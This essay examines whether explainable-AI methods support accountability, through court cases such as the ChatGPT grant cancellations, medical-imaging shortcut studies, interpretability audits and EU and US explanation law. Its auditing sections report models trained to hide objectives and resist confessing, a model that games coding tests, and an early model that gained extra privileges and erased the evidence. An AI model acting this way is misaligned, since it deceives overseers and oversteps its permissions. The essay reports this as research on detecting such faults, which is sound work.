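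Of the five things accountability needs, a language model's written reasons are best at supplying a standard, such as a limit on debt. They are much worse at supplying a true account, because nobody can tell from the text alone whether it reflects how the model reached its decision.

Checking is also difficult because outsiders often can't see the full chain of thought. Developers have reasons to withhold it, since competitors could train their own models on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information. Davies and Bearman recommend giving access to qualified outsiders such as governments and accredited researchers. This could help a regulator, but a refused applicant would still depend on someone else to examine the text, which can't itself provide a remedy or anyone who must answer for the decision.

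### Whose reasons are they?

Suppose a benefits office uses a language model to assess disability claims. The model recommends refusing a woman's claim on the grounds that she attends a weekly art class and so can work. A caseworker pastes this reason into a letter and signs it. The office might later attribute the reason to the model rather than to itself.

A US federal judge rejected a similar excuse in May 2026 in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026). The case concerned more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. The government had cancelled them in April 2025 at the direction of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a body that President Trump had set up to cut spending.

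Justin Fox, a DOGE official, was looking for grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). He pasted short descriptions of grants into ChatGPT, asked whether each one related "at all to DEI", and requested a yes or no with an explanation, all in under 120 characters. He didn't define DEI and didn't know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. He then copied the answers into the spreadsheets that DOGE used to choose which grants to cancel.

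Some of the rationales made little sense. ChatGPT linked a whaling museum's exhibition to DEI because the museum wanted visitors to have an "inclusive" experience. It also flagged a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes. McMahon suspected that ChatGPT might have been giving whatever reasons it inferred DOGE wanted.

The government argued that if anyone had classified grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. McMahon replied that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion, then adopted ChatGPT's rationales "wholesale as their own". The government couldn't name one grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's rationale. McMahon ruled that the cancellations violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no authority to cancel the grants.

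The generated rationales helped to hold the government to account because officials had acted on them, which made them evidence of the officials' own grounds. McMahon didn't need to know how ChatGPT had produced them, or whether they accurately described its calculations. For example, the rationale for one grant was that the project explored how Jewish writers had engaged with the Holocaust, and McMahon could compare that ground with the Constitution.

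The people who lost their grants did not get this account from the government's notice. In one version, the government told them that their grants no longer fitted the agency's needs and priorities, without mentioning DEI or ChatGPT. DOGE put the name of the agency's acting chairman on the notices, but he didn't know that DOGE had used ChatGPT. When questioned under oath, he agreed that some of the rationales were irrational or insufficient. The real grounds became known only through a lawsuit, which gave access to emails and spreadsheets.

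Tech Policy Press' *A Judicial Wakeup Call on Government by AI* concludes from the ruling that language models are tools, and warns that agencies may be tempted to rubber-stamp their output. The law firm Sidley's *When “The Devil Made Me Do It” Is Not a Defense* (2026) sees implications for any organisation that builds generative AI into its processes. That seems right as a principle, but the ruling is less useful to companies as a precedent because it came from a single trial court and rested on constitutional limits on the government. It was also unclear, when McMahon issued the ruling, whether the government would appeal, according to the Free Speech Center's *Judge rules Trump administration's cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional*.

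On McMahon's reasoning, the benefits office would have to answer for what its letter says about the art class. But the caseworker may not have given the claimant a good reason, or even thought about it. The claimant may have stopped attending the class months ago, and an hour of painting may be no evidence of whether she can hold down a job. The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* (2026) compares a model's unreliable reasons to pretext, which American courts already deal with when reviewing agencies' decisions. Judges must set aside arbitrary decisions by federal agencies, but they may struggle to tell whether a decision was reasonable if nobody can say what it was based on.

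The caseworker could make the reason her own by checking the facts, finding the rule that makes them relevant, and deciding whether she would refuse the claim on that ground. She would also need the time and authority to disagree with the model. She could then defend the refusal at an appeal, and how the model arrived at its recommendation would matter less.

But suppose the model is slightly more likely to recommend refusal when a claimant has a foreign name, and always gives an acceptable reason from the file. The caseworker could check every rationale and find it true and relevant, just as a loan officer could have accepted either of Claude's arguments about the same debt ratio. To detect the pattern, the office would have to run the same claims with different names and compare the results.

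## Whether explanation methods help investigators find faults

The benefits office could test whether foreign names affect its model's recommendations, but only if somebody thought to test names. Explanation methods might help by showing investigators something odd to look into. This is probably the strongest argument that explainable AI serves accountability, because experts have used these methods to expose serious faults in systems that looked accurate.

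### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known case is the pneumonia model that Lipton used as an example. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how the case came to light. In the mid-1990s, a large research project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.86 on one dataset, while logistic regression, a simple method, scored 0.77.

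The project also tried a less accurate system that learned readable rules, and one of its rules was that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often in the data, but only because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to remove it but rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. For example, if pregnant women also received more aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. They used logistic regression instead, in which they could change the weight for asthma.

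Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues built a model that adds up a separate curve for each fact about the patient, plus a few terms for pairs of facts. Doctors can view each part as a graph. On records of 14,199 patients, the model was slightly more accurate than a random forest, a common black-box method (0.858 against 0.846). The model learned the asthma pattern again, and its graphs also showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care, but wanted further investigation before changing the model.

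A graph like this can show that a model treats asthma as protective, but not why. The researchers needed medical knowledge to see that the pattern was suspicious, and knowledge of hospital practice to explain it.

Even then, they may have misjudged the fault. *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2023) argues that the model estimated the wrong probability. The data showed how likely patients were to survive with normal hospital care, but hospitals wanted to know who would survive at home. The original researchers had stated that they assumed the two would be similar for low-risk patients, but they differed for patients with asthma. The paper credits the interpretable model with exposing this, but objects to Caruana and colleagues then correcting individual terms by hand.

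The objection is a good one, because people will only correct patterns that look wrong to them. If treatment had distorted the model in a way that looked medically sensible, the error would have stayed. It is also not obvious what the corrected value should be. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), which presents a tool for editing such models, removes the effect of asthma. This gives asthma patients an average risk, although their true risk may well be higher.

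The case supports Rudin's argument for interpretable models more than it supports post hoc explanations, because the readable rules revealed the problem and nobody managed to explain the neural networks.

### Shortcuts in COVID-19 X-rays

Post hoc explanations played a larger part in a 2020 case. Several research groups had reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays very accurately. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained similar networks on similar data to find out what the networks were detecting. The 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites, while the negative images came from a collection of more than 112,000 at a single American hospital. A network could therefore do well by recognising where an image came from.

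The networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. The drop suggested that they were relying on something other than the disease, but it did not show what that was.

DeGrave and colleagues then made saliency maps with a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the image, the patients' shoulders, and the markers that show which side of the body is which. These markers differed in style between the positive and negative images.

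To check this, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The network's predicted odds of COVID-19 fell roughly 280-fold for the positive image and rose about a million-fold for the negative one. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and hardly any had as large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to be in the positive images, also raised the predicted odds.

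DeGrave and colleagues argue that the test on Spanish X-rays was not enough without the maps, because some shortcuts also work in other hospitals. For example, the position of the patient differed between positive and negative images in both of their datasets. A network that relied on position could pass an outside test without detecting any disease. They conclude that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for using such systems in clinics.

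That conclusion goes somewhat beyond their evidence. The maps helped experts who already had reason to be suspicious and could test their guesses by editing images. The study also examined copies of the published designs, not the published systems. It gave hospitals and journals good reason to question the developers, but it couldn't make them answer.

Other methods can find shortcuts too. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tests whether a network built to detect a particular shortcut can tell a dataset's positive and negative cases apart. It found shortcuts based on sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public dataset compiled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. A heat map would probably be poor at revealing these, because sharpness isn't confined to one part of an image. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control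 of Chest Radiographs* calls shortcuts a major reason so few COVID-19 imaging models were fit for clinical use, and recommends checking the data before building a model.

### Faults that nobody suspects

Successful cases like these don't show how often explanation methods miss a fault. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, measured this by planting faults. In one test, they pasted a hospital's tag onto every hand X-ray from children who had not reached puberty, then trained networks to estimate bone age from the X-rays. In other tests, they planted a striped pattern or a blurred background.

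They confirmed that the networks relied on the signal by adding it to images the networks had put in other categories. This changed a faulty network's answer to the category associated with the signal more than 85% of the time, compared with less than 10% of the time for sound networks.

When an investigator knew about a visible signal and looked at images containing it, feature attributions could reveal that the network relied on it. They worked less well when the signal was a blurred background. When the investigator didn't know about the signal and saw only images without it, none of the methods could conclusively reveal the fault. A heat map, for example, can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image. The attributions also wrongly suggested that sound networks relied on the signal.

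Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation or none. None of the explanations helped people detect the fault unless they had been warned about irrelevant signals. Even with a warning, only one method helped, and only when the signals were visible. That method requires the user to name a concept, such as stripes, and then measures how much the network depends on it.

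These results seem to conflict with the experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, in which students noticed that a wolf detector relied on snow. But snow was visible in most of the wolf photographs, and people could easily see that it was irrelevant. DeGrave and colleagues also had visible markers, and they already knew something was wrong because performance had fallen sharply. The graphs in the pneumonia model covered every input, so a doctor could notice asthma without suspecting it beforehand.

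*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more hopefully, that some post hoc explanations may be effective even when the signal is unknown, and it proposes a way to compare how well different explanation methods detect such signals. But a difference that researchers can measure may be too subtle for an engineer to notice, so an investigator still can't conclude that a model is sound after seeing many sensible heat maps.

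### Looking at a model's internal activity

Feature attributions explain an output only in terms of its inputs, such as words, pixels or amounts of debt. This limits their use when investigators suspect a hidden aim, which may not correspond to any particular word in the prompt. Other methods examine a network's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes between input and output. For example, a sparse autoencoder represents each list as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers can work out what a feature means by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

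Researchers at Anthropic have developed a way to turn activations into prose. In the method of Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, one copy of a language model writes a description of an activation, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training minimises the average of

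‖h − R(z)‖²

where h is the original activation, z is the description and R(z) is the reconstruction. If the reconstruction is close, the description has presumably captured much of the information in the activation. The trained reconstructions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in activations. But nothing in the formula requires the description to be true, or even readable.

The method helped Anthropic find a fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case it replied in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the question. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They found a similar pattern with Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish.

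Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. As with the X-ray markers, the explanation gave researchers a lead that they needed other evidence to confirm.

They can also test a description by editing it. When the model was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", they changed the description to mention a mouse, converted the edit into a change in the activation, and let the model continue. In roughly half of the attempts, this changed the rhyme, most often to "mouse" or "house". This is evidence that, at least in this example, the description captured something that influenced the output.

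However, the descriptions often invent details, and their general themes are more reliable than their specific claims. Investigators can check a claim about the text by reading the text, but they have no such check for a claim about what the model was doing internally. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites research that found that people could solve existing tests of such methods using only the model's conversations, and that the describing model often reports its own knowledge instead of the examined model's.

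*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) found some evidence that activations contain information a model doesn't otherwise report. When a small model, Qwen3-8B, had to identify things like the native language of an essay's writer, it was usually more accurate reading descriptions of its own activations than reading the essay. However, the much more capable Claude Opus 4.8 did far better from the essay alone, so the descriptions had less to add.

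Bazzani and Mossing also reduced the number of false claims by rewarding true ones late in training. But their improvements didn't make it easier to tell whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. They cite a study in which several methods that read activations, including this one, were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether editing a prompt would change the model's behaviour.

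This gap matters for accountability because whether an applicant would have got a loan under a different name is a question about changing the prompt. An investigator with access to the model would do better to change the name and run the model again.

### Searching for a hidden objective

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether investigators could find a hidden objective in a language model, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5. The model's training data included invented documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The study listed 52 things that reward models supposedly prefer, such as chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these preferences and hide that it was doing so. Some were harmful, such as an aversion to advising people to see a doctor.

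Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that four teams investigated a model without knowing its objective, and three found it. The exercise introduced a technique in which investigators make the model write the user's next message, which may reveal things it has learned to hide when replying as an assistant. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that earlier successes at this task depended crucially on access to the training data. In a 2025 follow-up, for example, automated investigators succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on data that included the invented documents used to train the model, but failed with one trained on other data. The autoencoder may have worked mainly as a complicated way to search for those documents.

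In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the task with an AI agent as the investigator and gave it no access to the training data. The agent found the objective 12% to 15% of the time with natural language autoencoders and less than 3% of the time without them, even when it had other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. When the agent could search only the part of the training data that contained the invented documents, it often found them almost immediately, and natural language autoencoders added nothing.

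This was real progress on a hard version of the task, and an agent's success rate isn't directly comparable to that of human teams. But the agent failed at least 85% of the time, so a company could hardly cite a failed search as evidence that a model has no hidden objective.

One model with one objective is also a narrow test. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. One behaviour was to favour Russia's interests subtly in discussions of policy. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses, and succeeded if any of them was right. The agent could always chat with the model, and the table shows how its success rate changed when it also had certain tools:

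| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model that writes varied passages of plain text for the examined model to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model that sets up varied conversations in which the examined model writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model that writes varied openings for the examined model's replies | 51.6% |
| Changing activations to make the examined model more honest | 22.3% |

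The three best tools require no access to the model's internals. The tools that do require access raised the agent's success rate on average from 40.2% to 46.9% with the models that were easiest to investigate. They slightly lowered it with models that had stronger training against confessing.

Some internal evidence misled the agent. Trying to make models more honest often led them to falsely admit to misconduct, and the agent wasted effort on these false leads. In other cases the evidence was relevant but the agent couldn't interpret it. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that only passed the tests. A sparse autoencoder found features related to programming competitions, but the agent kept asking generic questions and missed the cheating. A more capable agent might well have used this evidence better.

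*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports much better results for internal features. Its researchers planted three objectives, including advertising a fictional brand of mousse, in models from two families. The feature matching the planted objective ranked first in every run. But they ranked features by comparing conversations with and without the objective. An investigator who can already sort conversations this way has done much of the work of finding the fault, like a participant in the dog-breed study who had heard about the stripes.

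Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may also be easier to find than ones that emerge during ordinary training. Anthropic already uses natural language autoencoders to look for emergent behaviours before it releases models. Bazzani and Mossing describe how an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to gain extra privileges on a computer and then removed the evidence. The descriptions of the model's activations characterised this as an attempt to avoid detection. Anthropic was investigating its own model with its own method, so the findings can support accountability to others only if outsiders have enough access to check them.

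### The dispute over explainable AI in healthcare

Medical researchers disagree about whether hospitals should rely on explanations at all. In 2021, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam called current approaches to explainable AI in healthcare a "false hope". Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) report in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* that the three accept that explanations can be useful for understanding a system in general, but not for individual cases. A doctor often can't judge whether the explanation for one patient makes sense, and has to rely on unsupported intuition.

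Cinà and colleagues agree that this is a risk but argue that it applies mostly to images. If a map highlights a kidney, the doctor can't know whether the network has recognised the kidney or is responding to something else in the same place. But entries in a patient's record, such as body mass index and blood glucose, have a clear meaning. A doctor who sees that a model has treated a worrying blood test as harmless can decide not to trust it. Doctors could also help uncover faults in the system as a whole by reporting the problems they notice in individual cases.

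The point about records is fair, but an attribution with a meaningful label can still hide an error in the record, as it did with the loan applicant's debt. There is also not yet enough evidence that doctors will report unforeseen faults. In the dog-breed study, participants who had not been warned about the planted faults failed to spot them, and clinicians in the *JAMA* trial did little better with a biased model. Both studies used images, so they don't show whether doctors would do better with records.

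Other critics say that clinical trials are what matter, since doctors already use drugs that work for unknown reasons. Cinà and colleagues reply that hospitals don't have to choose between trials and explanations. Trials are slow and expensive, and developers could use explanations to discard implausible models before starting one. The pneumonia researchers did something very similar when they rejected the neural networks before a planned trial. Cinà and colleagues also point out that only trained specialists may operate an X-ray machine, so medicine does sometimes demand that users understand their tools. (Cinà worked part-time for the medical AI company Pacmed during the research.)

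The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, because both accept that explanations can help people study a system as a whole. Most of the successful fault-finding has been of this kind. DeGrave and colleagues could look at many heat maps, guess that the markers mattered and test the guess by swapping the markers. If a map had misled them, they would have found out from the test and lost only a little time. A doctor with one heat map and one patient can't run that test, and neither can a loan applicant with a refusal letter, so they need the explanation itself to be right.

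An explanation method can give investigators useful leads even if it isn't good enough to give users reasons for a decision. A company therefore can't justify showing doctors heat maps by citing researchers who used them to expose bad X-ray models. Cinà and colleagues don't think the methods are mature enough for guidelines to require particular ones. They suggest letting developers choose a method and making them justify the choice. A regulator could reasonably require that justification to include tests with the people who will receive the explanations.

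## What laws require and which methods can supply it

Several laws already require lenders to give reasons when they refuse someone, but their requirements differ. European data protection law entitles people to know how an automated decision about them was made. American credit law requires lenders to give the main reasons for a refusal. The EU's newer AI Act adds duties towards regulators, deployers and affected people, though the EU has postponed most of them. None of these laws prescribes an explanation method, and a method that satisfies one may not satisfy another.

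### A refused phone contract

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Lawyers argued for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, answered that question in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22).

A woman in Austria, called CK in the judgment, wanted to sign or extend a mobile phone contract that cost €10 a month. The operator refused because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, had automatically rated her not creditworthy enough. CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to tell her about the logic involved in the rating. The company challenged the order, arguing that a trade secret protected anything it hadn't already told her.

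In October 2019, a federal court found that the company had broken the GDPR because its explanation did not let CK understand how it had arrived at her score. The company had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". CK tried to have the judgment enforced, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for doing so, decided that the company had already done enough, even though the company had told her nothing new since the judgment.

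CK then went to the Administrative Court in Vienna, which appointed an expert to work out what the company had to disclose. The expert listed four things:

- the personal data it had used for each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value it had given her for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value.

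The expert also wanted CK to receive a list of scores the company had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so she could check the rest.

CK had good reason to check what she was told. The information she had received showed that she had very good credit, yet the company's actual profile had rated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The Vienna court worried that if people couldn't verify an explanation, any company could give them a false one and the right to an explanation would be worthless. It asked the Court of Justice what an explanation had to contain and whether CK had to be able to check it.

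### What the Court of Justice decided

The Court of Justice held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and of its result. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data concisely and intelligibly, however complex the calculation is.

The word "actually" in effect makes faithfulness a legal requirement. If the company did not weight CK's data equally, its statement about equal weighting fails that requirement, however reasonable it sounds. A local surrogate that misrepresents the lender's model would also fail, even if the lender sent it in good faith.

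An accurate explanation must also be concise and intelligible, so the Court of Justice ruled out simply sending people a complex formula or a detailed description of every step. It tentatively suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is very close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017 with the GDPR in mind. But the person must also be able to understand which of their data the company used and, according to the Court's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how it used them.

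The Court of Justice dealt less completely with the worry about false explanations. It relied on CK's separate rights to see and check the personal data the company holds about her, and to see the credit profile the company actually produced for the phone operator. If that profile differs from the result the company reported to her, the company must explain the difference. The Court did not say that an explanation must itself contain enough information for the recipient to verify it.

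A company that believes the information includes trade secrets or other people's data must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law that normally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret was therefore incompatible with the GDPR.

This arrangement seems sensible because the forum doing the checking can see what the applicant can't, but somebody has to become suspicious first. CK noticed a problem because the explanation contradicted the refusal. If the company had falsely blamed her short time at her address, the explanation would have fitted the refusal and she might never have gone to court. Even with such an obvious contradiction, more than five years passed between the federal court's judgment and the Court of Justice's ruling, and the Vienna court still had to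 decide the case.

The ruling would help the loan applicant whose file contains someone else's debt. She could ask for the recorded figure, see that it is 20 instead of 8, and have it corrected. However, she would do this through her right to see her data. A lender could explain its procedure perfectly without mentioning the figure of 20.

### When a score counts as a decision

The GDPR right covers only decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A lender might hope to avoid it by buying a score from another company and having an employee sign the refusal letter.

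The Court of Justice had already limited this tactic in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from the agency. The court held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise the agency would know how it had calculated the score but owe no explanation, while the lender might owe one but be unable to give it. The Austrian case was on hold until this ruling, but the Vienna court said the ruling did not answer its questions about what an explanation must contain.

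It is still unclear how much weight a lender can give a score before the lender is drawing "strongly" on it. A decision may fall outside the rule if a loan officer considers the score alongside an interview and several years of bank statements. The AI Act could matter most in such cases.

### Four duties in the AI Act

Most duties in the AI Act concern "high-risk" systems. These include certain products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices (Annex I), and systems for listed uses, such as credit scoring (Annex III). The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it.

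| Article | Who must explain | Who receives the explanation | Start date for Annex III systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Provider | Authorities | 2 December 2027 |
| 13 | Provider | Deployer | 2 December 2027 |
| 14 | Provider, through the system's design | Staff who oversee the system | 2 December 2027 |
| 86 | Deployer | Affected person | 2 August 2026, though its effect before December 2027 is unclear |

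**Article 11** requires a provider to write technical documentation before putting a system on the market. The documentation must cover the system's general logic, what it optimises, the main design choices and the reasons for them. This comes closer to justification than a feature attribution does, because the provider has to explain why it chose a goal or accepted a trade-off. Pamuk wants officials to defend such choices in public, but under the Act this documentation goes to authorities.

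*Article 13*, as published by the European Commission, requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Its instructions must state the system's accuracy, its limits and any known circumstances that could create risks. They must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". A provider may therefore not have to include a method like SHAP, as long as deployers can interpret the output another way.

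**Article 14**, on human oversight, requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, and override it. An explanation that pleases a loan officer but doesn't help her notice mistakes would do little to meet this requirement, and in most of the experiments explanations didn't help people reject more bad advice.

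The European Commission's *Article 86* gives an affected person the right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers nearly all the uses in Annex III but not Annex I products, so a patient whose scan an AI device misread would usually have to look elsewhere for an explanation.

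Unlike the GDPR right, Article 86 does not require the decision to be wholly automated, but it applies only where no other EU law already provides the right. An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because the GDPR already provides a similar right. That is probably true of fully automated refusals. It is less true when a loan officer uses a score but makes the decision herself, since the GDPR right may not apply to that decision.

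### Whether Article 86 already applies

The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for Annex I systems a year later. Less than two weeks before the first date, the EU published an amendment known as the AI Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It moved the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The Parliament and Council said they delayed the duties because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the responsible authorities.

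The amended Article 113, which sets the dates, postpones only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which include Articles 11, 13 and 14. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, under "Remedies", so the general date still governs it, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the amendment left that date unchanged. On the wording of Article 113, Article 86 has therefore applied since 2 August 2026. *Article 86*, on the law-tracking website artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the same date. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, from the law firm White & Case, also notes that the delay is limited to Chapter III.

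However, a lender has two arguments that the right doesn't yet cover its system. First, Article 86 applies to "high-risk" systems listed in Annex III, and the rule that classifies those systems as high-risk has been postponed to December 2027. Second, the amended Article 111 may be a bigger obstacle. Under it, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before that date only if the systems' design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this would exclude every system now in use unless it is significantly redesigned, so Article 86 would be in force but apply to almost no systems.

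An applicant could reply that the legislators listed exactly which parts they were postponing and left Article 86 out. They wanted to give providers more time to meet requirements for which no standards existed, but a lender doesn't need a technical standard to tell an applicant why it refused her. This reading fits the amendment better, but it is hard to reconcile with the wording of Article 111, and a court may have to settle the matter.

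Even if Article 86 applies, people may not know that they can use it. The deployer's duty to tell people when it uses a high-risk system on them is in one of the postponed sections.

EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position of nine civil society groups, objects that the delay rewards providers for getting systems onto the market early. Systems launched before December 2027 may avoid the full high-risk duties indefinitely unless they change significantly. The European Parliament and Council say this exemption also covers new copies of the same model, so a provider that sold one copy before the deadline could keep selling the unchanged product for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if they are unchanged.

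EDRi also criticises an amendment that cut information from the public database of AI systems. A provider can sometimes decide that a system used in a listed area is not high-risk. It must register that decision, but the amendment removed its reasons from the public entry. A person affected by an exempted system loses the right in Article 86 and can't read why the provider exempted it. Providers can't exempt credit scoring this way, because the Act always treats profiling of people in a listed area as high-risk.

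### What an Article 86 explanation should contain

The Act doesn't define a "clear and meaningful" explanation. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from an association of European consumer organisations, argues that the Court of Justice's reasoning in CK's case should guide how the phrase is interpreted. Both laws use the word "meaningful", and both rights exist so that people can exercise other rights. An explanation should therefore be judged by what the recipient can do with it.

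BEUC argues that explanations should help people recognise breaches of the AI Act, since anyone who suspects one can complain to a market surveillance authority. An explanation might need to reveal, for example, that nobody was effectively overseeing the system or that the provider had not properly validated it. BEUC also wants deployers to offer explanations without waiting for a request, and to give reasons promptly if they refuse to provide one.

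This goes well beyond the wording of Article 86, which mentions only the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A company is also unlikely to volunteer that its oversight was poor. But BEUC is right that an explanation has little value for accountability if it can't support a complaint. It has asked the EU for guidelines that would make this link explicit.

Even on a narrow reading, Article 86 requires information that no explanation method produces. SHAP can divide a score among the model's inputs, but it can't show whether the loan officer followed the score, overruled it or barely looked at it. The deployer has to record that. If the officer refused the loan partly because of something the applicant said in an interview, that is a main element of the decision, and it won't appear in any analysis of the model.

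### American refusal notices

People refused credit in the United States have had a right to learn the reasons since the 1970s. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must usually notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must either give its reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The rule applies whether a person, a simple scorecard or a neural network made the decision.

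The reasons must be specific, and they must be the principal ones. A lender can't merely say that the applicant failed to reach the pass mark. The official commentary on the regulation adds several details:

- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant wouldn't see what it has to do with credit.
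- More than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.
- The lender need not say how or why a factor counted against her, so "length of residence" is enough.

The first of these resembles the European requirement to describe what the company "actually applied". The last is much weaker than European law. A notice that lists only "debt" wouldn't show the applicant how much debt the lender had recorded or how much less would have been enough for approval.

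The commentary also describes two ways to choose the principal reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either for all applicants or for those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. Any other method is acceptable if it gives substantially similar results to either one.

Regulation B permits both of these comparisons, even though switching between them changed the main reason for the loan refusal from income to debt. With two factors this hardly matters, because the lender can list both. But a lender with 60 factors and room for four could choose a comparison that keeps an awkward factor off the notice, and it wouldn't have to tell the applicant which comparison it had used. The test of "substantially similar" results is also less strict than it sounds, since the two approved methods can produce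 different results.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for the regulation, has published two circulars about complex algorithms. The 2022 circular says that a lender can't use a model so opaque that the lender can't give specific and accurate reasons. It adds that post hoc explanations only approximate a model. Lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may not be possible for less interpretable models. The 2023 circular warns lenders not to pick the nearest item from the bureau's sample list if it doesn't reflect the real reason. A lender that bases a decision on where someone shops, for example, probably can't just write "purchasing history".

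It is uncertain how much weight these circulars carry in 2026. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, and new leadership can abandon guidance far more easily than a regulation. But the duty to give specific and accurate reasons does not depend on the circulars, because it is in Regulation B and its commentary. Without the circulars, lenders would lose the plain statement that an unvalidated approximation isn't good enough.

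As in Europe, the applicant whose file shows the wrong debt would need a different right to correct it. If the figure came from a credit agency, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the lender to name the agency, and she can get a free copy of her report and dispute the error. She would at least know where to look from the word "debt" on the notice.

### How the methods compare

The table below summarises how well each kind of explanation fits these duties, assuming the lender has implemented the method competently and honestly.

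| Explanation | GDPR and Article 86 | Regulation B | Articles 11, 13 and 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple interpretable model, with the applicant's figures | Good | Good | Good |
| Counterfactual | Good on what would change the result, but may omit data that the model used | Weak, because it doesn't rank the reasons | Useful for testing |
| SHAP | Partial | Good for simple scorecards, doubtful for complex models | Useful to developers, but little evidence that it improves oversight |
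| LIME | Weak, unless the lender validates each explanation | Weak, for the same reason | Useful for finding faults |
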